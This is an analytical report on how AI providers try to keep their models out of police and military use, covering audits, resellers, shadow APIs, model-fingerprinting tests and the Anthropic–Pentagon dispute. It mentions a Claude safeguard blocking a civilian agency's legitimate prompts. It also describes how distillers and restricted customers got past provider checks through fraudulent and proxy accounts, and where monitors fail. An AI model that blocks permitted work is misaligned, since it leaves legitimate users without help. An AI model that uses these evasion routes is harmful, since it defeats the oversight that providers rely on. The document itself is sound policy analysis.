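Threat reports count the cases that a provider found. If a provider reports ten surveillance customers one year and twenty the next, surveillance use may have doubled, or the provider may have hired more investigators or decided to publish more. Readers can't tell which without knowing how many such customers there were and how thoroughly the provider searched for them.

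The provider writes the reports itself and has an interest in appearing vigilant. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing its failures, such as the ban in Mali that came too late. It also publishes some evidence that outsiders can check, including web addresses and posts that matched Claude's output word for word. But outsiders can't check the cases it missed or chose to leave out.

An auditor would first need access to accounts that the provider had not flagged. In the example of a million business accounts, the classifier flags 11,880 and misses 100 police accounts among the other 988,120. An auditor who checked a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would expect to find about one police account. Checking the sample at ten minutes per account would take about 1,667 hours and give almost no idea of how many police accounts the classifier had missed.

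Test accounts would be much more efficient. The auditor could open 100 accounts, have former police officers use them for realistic work, and count how many the provider detected. If it detected 95, its true recall for work of that kind would probably be between 89% and 98%. The provider's investigators must not know about the test, and it would cover only the behaviour the testers thought to imitate. It should also include accounts doing similar work for insurers and solicitors, to measure how many the provider wrongly flagged.

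Tips from outsiders offer an easier way to check the classifier's recall. If journalists and other providers reported 50 police accounts, and the classifier had already flagged 40 of them, its recall would be about 80% for accounts that outsiders notice. Recall for better-hidden accounts would presumably be lower. A provider could publish its recall on reported accounts now, since it only needs to record whether it had already flagged each account when the tip arrived.

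For each flag, the auditor would also need records showing how long the customer had been active, who reviewed the account, what evidence they used and whether the customer appealed. Under zero data retention, the provider may no longer have the text behind a flag, so the auditor could check what the reviewer decided but not whether the decision was justified. For customers on cloud platforms, the auditor might also have to examine Amazon's or Google's records.

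European law already requires some reporting in a standard form. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies templates that the company had to complete on its content moderation, enforcement and complaints. The templates cover only certain features of Claude.ai and don't measure what the company missed. A government that ordered a sector restriction could use a similar template to require providers to report how many accounts they reviewed, closed and restored in that sector, broken down by access route.

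## Resellers, routers and cloud platforms: what audits have measured

A provider knows much less about customers who reach it through an intermediary. Suppose a model router has 10,000 equally active business customers, 20 of which do police work, and sends all their requests to OpenAI from one account. The classifier in the earlier example would flag about 1.19% of the account's requests. It would flag 1% if the router had no police customers, so OpenAI could conclude almost nothing from the difference. If OpenAI closed the account anyway, it would cut off 9,980 customers that had broken no rule.

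The router could help by labelling each request with a customer number. OpenAI could then group the traffic by customer, but it would still wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 customers while looking for the 20.

### Who knows the customer

| Route | Who holds the identity data | Who can monitor use | Who can cut off the end customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company, and the provider where it handles the data | The cloud company, and the provider for products it runs itself |
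| Gateway using the customer's own key | The provider and the gateway | Both | Either |
| Router using its own account | The router | Both, but the provider sees mixed traffic | The router, or the provider if requests carry customer labels |
| Software product with the model inside | The vendor | Both, but the provider may not know who is typing | The vendor, or the provider if requests carry user labels |
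| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller, if anyone | Both, but the provider sees misleading accounts | The reseller; the provider can only close the accounts behind it |
| Borrowed or stolen account | The provider, but for the wrong person | The provider | The provider or the account's real owner |

Cloud companies often know their customers better than an AI provider does, because they bill those customers and may already sell them storage and other software. Amazon or Microsoft could probably recognise most police forces among its direct customers, but it would be turning away good customers to enforce another company's rule. Databricks, a data platform, reproduces OpenAI's usage policies in its documentation, which informs customers of the rules, but someone still has to check how they use the models. A contractor that resells access inside its own software, as Palantir has done with Claude,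 puts another company between the provider and the user.

Gateways and routers look alike to a developer but differ in how much information the model provider gets about the customer. Cloudflare's gateway can forward requests with the customer's own OpenAI key, in which case OpenAI has an account for each customer. Vercel's gateway accepts a single Vercel key, and Vercel deals with OpenAI on the customer's behalf, so a police contractor could use the gateway without opening an OpenAI account.

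OpenAI has a partial remedy for software products. Its *Safety best practices* asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable, scrambled version of the end user's name or email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company warns a customer whose GPT-5 traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, and usually stops the customer's access to the model if the requests continue for seven days. With identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual user instead.

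The same identifiers would let OpenAI group one officer's requests within a report-writing tool and block that officer. They would not identify the officer's employer, and OpenAI recommends but does not require them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also describe an option for developers to let people connect their own ChatGPT accounts to a product. OpenAI would then at least know which ChatGPT user was involved, though the officer may have connected a personal account.

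When access goes through an unauthorised reseller, the provider can't reliably identify who is using its model and has no partner to ask. The software developer Schmalbach points out that the reseller chooses the upstream account and the model and keeps the logs. Its customers can't tell where their requests go. If a provider closes the upstream account, the reseller can move its customers to another one without telling them.

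Identity checks do little to stop people from using borrowed or stolen accounts, because the documents are genuine but belong to someone else. If a detective used a spouse's subscription, the provider would have a verified name, a valid payment card and no sign that a police force was involved. The spouse would also have no reason to report the use, unlike the owner of a stolen account.

### Where the 45.83% comes from

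*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines shadow APIs, its term for services that sell access to well-known models, including in regions where the provider doesn't, without documenting where the access comes from. It reports that 45.83% of fingerprint checks failed, a figure that commentators on unofficial resale often quote.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, they identified 92 projects that called a language model's API, including 21 that used a shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four have since closed. A provider that wanted these resellers to check their customers' sectors would first have to find out who the resellers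 were.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints in all. An endpoint is the address to which a customer sends requests for a particular model. They used a tool called LLMmap to send each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the best match was not the advertised model. Two of the services sold what they called GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

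The percentage therefore describes 24 endpoints at three services in late 2025, not the share of resellers that cheat. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to extend it to the other 14 services. Four of the 11 mismatches may not be fraud. In those cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so the tool may have confused related models.

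There is better evidence that customers got worse service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. All three had passed the fingerprint check for this model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money.

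### How KBF works

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, named after a model's "knowledge boundary". Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, which a model answers the same way each time but other models often answer differently. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer, because the test measures agreement with the official model, not accuracy.

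The auditor proceeds in three steps:

1. Ask the official model to produce obscure facts with numerical answers, then keep the questions that it answers consistently when asked again in different ways.
2. Put these questions to the official model once more and count how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. From this count, calculate an upper bound on its normal rate of disagreement, *p*₀, with 99% confidence.
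3. Put the questions to the suspect endpoint and count the disagreements, *k*, among *n* valid answers. If an endpoint with a disagreement rate of *p*₀ would produce *k* or more disagreements less than 5% of the time, flag it.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditors used 224 questions. The official model contradicted itself on about three of them, which gives an upper bound of about 4.4% on its rate of self-contradiction. The auditors would flag an endpoint only if it disagreed with the official model on at least about 16 questions, or 7%. One reseller's endpoint disagreed on 5.4% and passed, while another's disagreed on 13.4% and was flagged.

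Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 models from eight families. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the replacement was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. KBF detected all 155 such substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. A further 28 tests in September 2026 also produced no false alarms. Even with 44 clean results, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 6 or 7%.

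The researchers also compared KBF with older methods, including LLMmap and Model Equality Testing (MET), which Zhang and colleagues had used as a second check. The researchers altered settings an honest reseller might change, such as the model's instructions and how much its answers vary.

| Method | False alarms, standard settings | False alarms, altered settings | Substitutions caught, altered settings |
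|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| MET | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

KBF's designers ran this comparison themselves, so another team should repeat it, but it does raise doubts about the 45.83% figure (11 of 24 endpoints). If LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 in 16 honest endpoints, it would flag seven or eight of 24 even if no reseller cheated. Zhang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of only 3% in their own controlled test, which would mean less than one false alarm in 24. How many of the 11 flagged endpoints were real substitutions depends a lot on which rate is closer to the truth.

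In a field test of resellers, KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven flagged endpoints sold Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them but the more expensive version on only one. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between a reseller's prices and the loss of accuracy.

A reseller that substitutes the model for only some requests is harder to catch. In simulations where the replacement was a budget model, KBF detected the substitution 95% of the time only if the reseller swapped at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an earlier study of such audits, concluded that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

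### Identifying the model but not the customer

All these audits test intermediaries from the customer's side. They can show whether a reseller that advertises GPT-5.4 really supplies it, but not who else is buying, so a reseller could pass every KBF test while selling much of its capacity to police forces.

The audits still help a provider enforce a sector restriction, because they help it decide which resellers to pursue. If a police force buys "GPT-5" from a reseller and gets GLM-4-9B, it hasn't used OpenAI's model. If the model is genuine, OpenAI can trace the access with the kind of test purchase described earlier. Testing the reseller's customer checks would still require someone to pose as a police contractor. A KBF audit costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra once the questions are ready, so a provider can afford to run one alongside these tests.

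### Extraction through proxy accounts

The best evidence of what providers can do about unauthorised resale comes from their efforts against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also produce.

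The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access. According to The Hacker News (2026), one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones that Anthropic banned. The networks spread their traffic over cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API, so no single company saw all of it. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

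ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's September report on later, larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. Some of the companies had used stolen credit cards and API keys, and others had bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. If police officers use a cheap reseller, the witness statements they upload could therefore end up in another company's training data.

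Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. For an operation the size of Alibaba's, that would leave between about 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges. The higher figure is nearly as many as all three campaigns in the February report combined.

Even the lower figure is impressive against well-funded opponents, but the result would be hard to repeat for police use. A distiller needs millions of answers good enough to train on, so a provider can hinder distillation by making the answers slower to collect or less useful. A detective may need only 20 summaries a month, too few to stand out in a proxy network's traffic. But if a provider shut down the network to stop distillation, the detective would lose access too.

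### Anthropic's ownership rule

Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies whose majority owners are in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. This is one of the few rules that, like a sector restriction, exclude customers because of who they are, regardless of how they plan to use the model.

Anthropic restated the rule in the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the rule covers any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification. The mention of control closes a gap, since an investor can control a company with a minority of its shares.

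A company's ownership is easier to check than the sector it works in. Its registration and shareholder records exist before it applies, and it can't change its owners from one request to the next. Anthropic's ownership rule should therefore work reasonably well against a subsidiary that signs up under its own name, though Anthropic does not appear to have published how many such companies it has turned away.

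The rule has worked poorly against companies willing to hide. According to Fortune (2026), the three Chinese companies in the February case got around the limits by routing their traffic through proxy services. The September report covers seven companies whose activity Anthropic disrupted at least three months after the rule took effect. Blaming the ownership test itself would be unfair, because proxy networks hide the companies whose owners Anthropic would need to check.

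Regional restrictions also harm legitimate users. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers that used shadow APIs worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using these services as misconduct in itself. Many of the researchers may have only wanted to run an experiment on a named model, and some probably published results from a different one.

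### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

OpenAI tries to make intermediaries do some of the enforcement. Its rule of 20 November 2026 requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an approved company must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any problems and coordinate enforcement with other services.

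Coordination could be the most valuable of these duties for a sector restriction. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, takes coordination to mean that a user banned from one service must not be able to use another. Routers would then need a shared blacklist like the one banks use for merchants, and each would have to know its customers well enough to recognise any who were on the list.

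Exempting companies that only build a model into an application saves OpenAI from having to review a huge number of ordinary software companies. But a product such as Axon's Draft One hides its users from OpenAI at least as well as a router does. A police vendor still needs OpenAI's approval for law enforcement use, however it gets access, yet the new review of intermediaries won't reveal vendors that fail to ask. The boundary of the exemption is also unclear, because a chat window with a police logo could count as an application even though it passes on whatever the officer types.

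#### Safety or competition

OpenAI says it wants consistent safeguards on every service that offers its models. Some of these safeguards, such as monitoring and abuse investigations, are outside the model, and a careless intermediary can weaken them. Similarly, OpenAI's policy opposes distillation because a model trained on OpenAI's outputs may acquire the abilities without the safeguards.

Huxiu's analysis emphasises money instead. Some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, which takes business from OpenAI. The word 招安 in the article's title refers to an emperor offering outlaws a pardon in return for their service. Huxiu argues that OpenAI would rather control the resellers than try to wipe them out, because they reach customers it can't easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation.

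Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a service with more than two million users founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. Customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu concludes that b.ai will have to change a great deal or stop offering GPT models, because a service that doesn't know its customers can hardly investigate them. It also expects the approval process to protect large, compliant routers such as OpenRouter from smaller competitors.

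Both motives are plausible, and the same measures serve both. Closing a pool of fraudulent accounts protects OpenAI's revenue and removes users it can't identify. The competition concern is more serious for honest routers, because they attract customers mainly by making it easy to switch to another company's model. OpenAI can now withhold its models from businesses that help its customers leave. If it refuses a router with good customer checks, or demands that the router stop promoting cheaper rivals, the safety explanation will be hard to believe. OpenAI's motives would be easier to judge if it published its approval criteria and its reasons for refusals.

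#### Early effects

The rule has been in force for about two weeks, and there is little evidence yet of what it has changed. OpenAI's notice confirming that the rule took effect doesn't name any company OpenAI has approved or refused. Existing agreements remain valid, so the largest platforms may not have had to do anything.

Researchers could measure the effect on unofficial resellers by repeating the KBF audit. In its field test, all six platforms sold a version of GPT-5.4 that KBF could not distinguish from the official one. If several have stopped selling GPT models by next spring, or have started supplying a different model under the same name, the rule or OpenAI's enforcement of it has probably had some effect. A rise in resellers' prices would suggest that cheap accounts had become harder to obtain. Neither result would show whether fewer police officers were using the models.

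### What users do when a provider turns them away

When a provider blocks police users, most of them may switch to other models. If OpenAI's rule removed 1,000 of 2,000 police accounts, 800 of those users might move to another provider or an open-weight model. OpenAI would then correctly report a 50% fall in police use of its own models, but police use of AI overall would have fallen by only 10%.

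Switching models is easiest for the routine work that makes up much of police use. Zhang and colleagues found that a reseller's version of GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good desktop computer. In their tests, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on advanced science questions and Qwen scored 42.9%, while on competition mathematics the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%. A police force denied a leading model would probably notice the difference in a complicated fraud analysis, but perhaps not in a five-point summary of a witness statement.

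Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models make controlling AI through a few large computing companies partly obsolete, and Gomes, who argues that restricting access to such models without also controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. These arguments seem strongest for organisations with their own computers and technical staff. A small police force without either is more likely to turn to another company's chatbot, which may have its own restrictions.

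Switching to another model or supplier can also make matters worse. A force that leaves OpenAI for a local model is no longer bound by the usage policy's requirement for human review, and no provider can see if it starts ranking suspects. An officer who turns to an unauthorised reseller may get a weaker model and lose control of confidential statements. But a force might instead choose a provider that offers better terms for criminal justice data, which would benefit the people named in the files.

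Vendors are slower to switch models than individual officers, who can open another chatbot in a minute. A company that sells report-writing software has to test a new model, adjust its product and perhaps renegotiate its contracts with police forces. A restriction aimed at vendors would therefore delay police use for longer, and it might stop a product that depended on one model's particular strengths. A user who switches to a rival looks the same in OpenAI's records as one who gives up AI altogether, so researchers would have to ask police forces and examine their purchases to find out how much use had disappeared.

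## Case reports from military and intelligence customers

OpenAI loses only a small subscription if it closes a detective's personal account, but restricting a defence ministry is much harder. The ministry can run a model on networks that the provider's staff can't enter, the law keeps much of its work secret, and it may be able to punish a supplier that refuses it. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how companies fared when they tried to limit military and intelligence customers: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

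These three cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and company statements. They can't show how often military customers break the rules, because a ministry that broke a rule quietly would not be among them. But a single case can prove that a control can fail or that a provider can use it. Anthropic's case is also better documented than anything in the providers' threat reports, because the Pentagon had lawyers, access to its own systems and a strong motive to contradict Anthropic in court.

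### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, an arrangement Judge Rita Lin described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. These include Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and the AI platform of the software contractor Palantir, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026).

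Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than its public one. As of January 2026, the policy allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions are use restrictions, because Anthropic wanted the military as a customer but objected to two things it might do.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene. Anthropic can't read the scores. Lin described the usage policy for Pentagon work as purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the military had broken the policy, some of the evidence might have been in those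 scores, which only the customer or its contractors could read.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, had the opposite experience in 2025. The commercial model's technical safeguard blocked some of the agency's legitimate prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look much the same whoever asks them. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

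Anthropic has had more control before a sale. Albergotti reports that in September 2025 the company turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic could refuse because the contractors asked first. Of these cases, this one is the closest to unapproved police use.

### The Maduro raid

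On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti believes Claude played no meaningful role.

Accounts conflict about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, which suggested that Anthropic might disapprove. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a regular meeting, and the executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called that account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

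The Pentagon's evidence in court was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude. Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job. The Pentagon identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

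In all these versions, whatever Anthropic learned about the raid came from people, not from its own monitoring. If it did ask whether Claude had been involved, it presumably didn't already know. But sources quoted by NBC News said that Anthropic had high visibility into how the military used Claude. Both might be true if "visibility" meant regular conversations with Palantir. A source also told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Without access to the prompts, Anthropic must have based that confidence largely on what the customer and its contractors told it.

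In June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

### What the courts learned about control

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors.

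Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave evidence that Anthropic can't access the Pentagon's systems to alter a deployed model, shut it down or read the prompts. He said that a deployed model does not change on its own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version and supply it as a replacement. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each version before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

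The government did not rebut this evidence. By August it had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was not inherently riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin did not inspect the software, so her finding depends on Ramasamy's declaration and the lack of a rebuttal. That lack is still strong evidence, because the Pentagon ran the systems and had every reason to produce a counterexample.

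The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, looked at a longer period. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and asked whether the Pentagon's concern about an unpredictable model remained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his later answer in the majority opinion, that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

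Both courts can be right about the technology. Anthropic could not control Claude while the Pentagon was using it, or tell whether the model was choosing targets. It had some control over new versions, because it could train a future Claude to refuse to choose targets. But the Pentagon could test the new version, reject it and keep the old one until a competitor offered something better.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

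In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do, and that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

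In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official arguing the Pentagon's side said that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude block one unexpectedly. Michael later gave an example, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. It is easy to see why a commander would reject that procedure, even if it would be reasonable for a bank.

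On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that excludes a company from military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

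Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the sanctions, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences. Anthropic gave these figures as a litigant, and the courts later blocked part of the sanctions, but the figures suggest that its refusal put at risk many times the contract's value. A smaller provider, or one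 that sold mostly to government, might have given in.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, and the results differed.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a 2010 law on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
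| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also manipulation that denies a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
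| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied on the fact that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the CDC, and found no sign that the agency believed Anthropic had acted maliciously or was unhappy with the solution. The majority read the 2018 law to mean that this didn't matter, because Anthropic's restrictions could be a risk even if its intentions were noble.

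This is awkward for any provider that wants to enforce its rules by technical means, because a classifier or a trained refusal can stop a model from working, while a contract clause can't. On the majority's reading, the more reliably a provider can prevent a forbidden military use, the stronger the case for excluding its product.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

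On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with military contractors.

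The Pentagon has thus created its own sector restriction. After earlier court decisions in March and April, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other customers. Enforcing that raises the same problems as keeping a model out of police work. An engineer might use Claude to write software for an airline, and the company might later sell the same software to the air force. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

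The D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth could choose a broad ban, a "clean break," over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. Banks reason the same way when they refuse a whole line of business. The Pentagon has audit rights, security clearances and enormous buying power. If it finds checking each use too expensive, a model provider with millions of small accounts probably will too.

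### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order against Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. The company announced three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected, and then adds conditions, several of which are narrower than the announced limits. The ban on OpenAI's system independently directing autonomous weapons, for example, applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the policy stopped requiring it, the ban might no longer apply. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published text gives a version date only for the directive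 on autonomous weapons.

On 2 March, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause to bar deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, which closes an obvious gap. But the clause covers only intentional surveillance, so it would not apply to the case that worries Amodei, in which an AI system collects more than its user intended.

The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. This is a sector restriction within a single customer, and probably one of the easier terms to enforce, because OpenAI can choose which organisations to supply. Stopping another military office from running a query and passing the answer to an excluded agency would be harder.

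#### Cloud deployment and cleared engineers

OpenAI relies more on the way it supplies the model than on the wording. It runs the model in the cloud and does not install it on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. It keeps its own safety systems, including classifiers it can run and update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

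If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it puts the company in a much stronger position than Anthropic. Anthropic handed over a static model and could not read the monitor's scores, whereas OpenAI says it can verify for itself whether the Pentagon has crossed OpenAI's limits. Cloud deployment is the most convincing part of the arrangement, because a drone can't use the model without a connection. It doesn't rule out every autonomous weapon, since a system with a reliable link could send images to a data centre and receive instructions back. OpenAI's classifiers would then have to detect what the images were for.

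Limits on surveillance would also be hard to enforce. If an analyst uploads 5,000 phone records and asks which numbers called each other most often, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the numbers belong to Americans or whether a court has approved the search. A cleared engineer could ask, but OpenAI has not said how many engineers it has in place, how much of the traffic they can read, or what happens if the military refuses to answer.

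According to Lin's order, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI's assurances also come from an interested party. No outsider has reported testing the classifiers in a classified setting. No violation has been made public, which could mean that none occurred or that none came to light.

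If OpenAI did find a violation, it could end the contract, but it might then face the same designation as Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to OpenAI as well, because OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety systems. Henderson similarly said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

#### The principles of July 2026

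In July, OpenAI published its principles for national security work and applied them to the existing Pentagon agreement. The principles are more detailed than the February announcement and more permissive on weapons. OpenAI won't support systems that choose and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation, but a human need not approve each action as long as people decide the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance. OpenAI allows work on targeting after closer scrutiny.

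The OpenAI principles also rule out "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring within a country. A government could argue that a programme approved by its own lawyers was neither. Another part of the principles addresses this risk, at least in writing. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee its use, and that officials with the necessary authority and access should be able to check high-risk work, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where needed. OpenAI's description of the Pentagon agreement mentions the company's own staff but no outside inspector.

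### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case is the only one of the three in which the company publicly confirmed signs of a breach and disabled services. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

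In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence of a breach of its terms. The later findings suggest that this review missed something important, and that a provider may find no violations because its search was too limited, even when the customer has broken its terms.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. They worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They did not read the Israeli ministry's stored content, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

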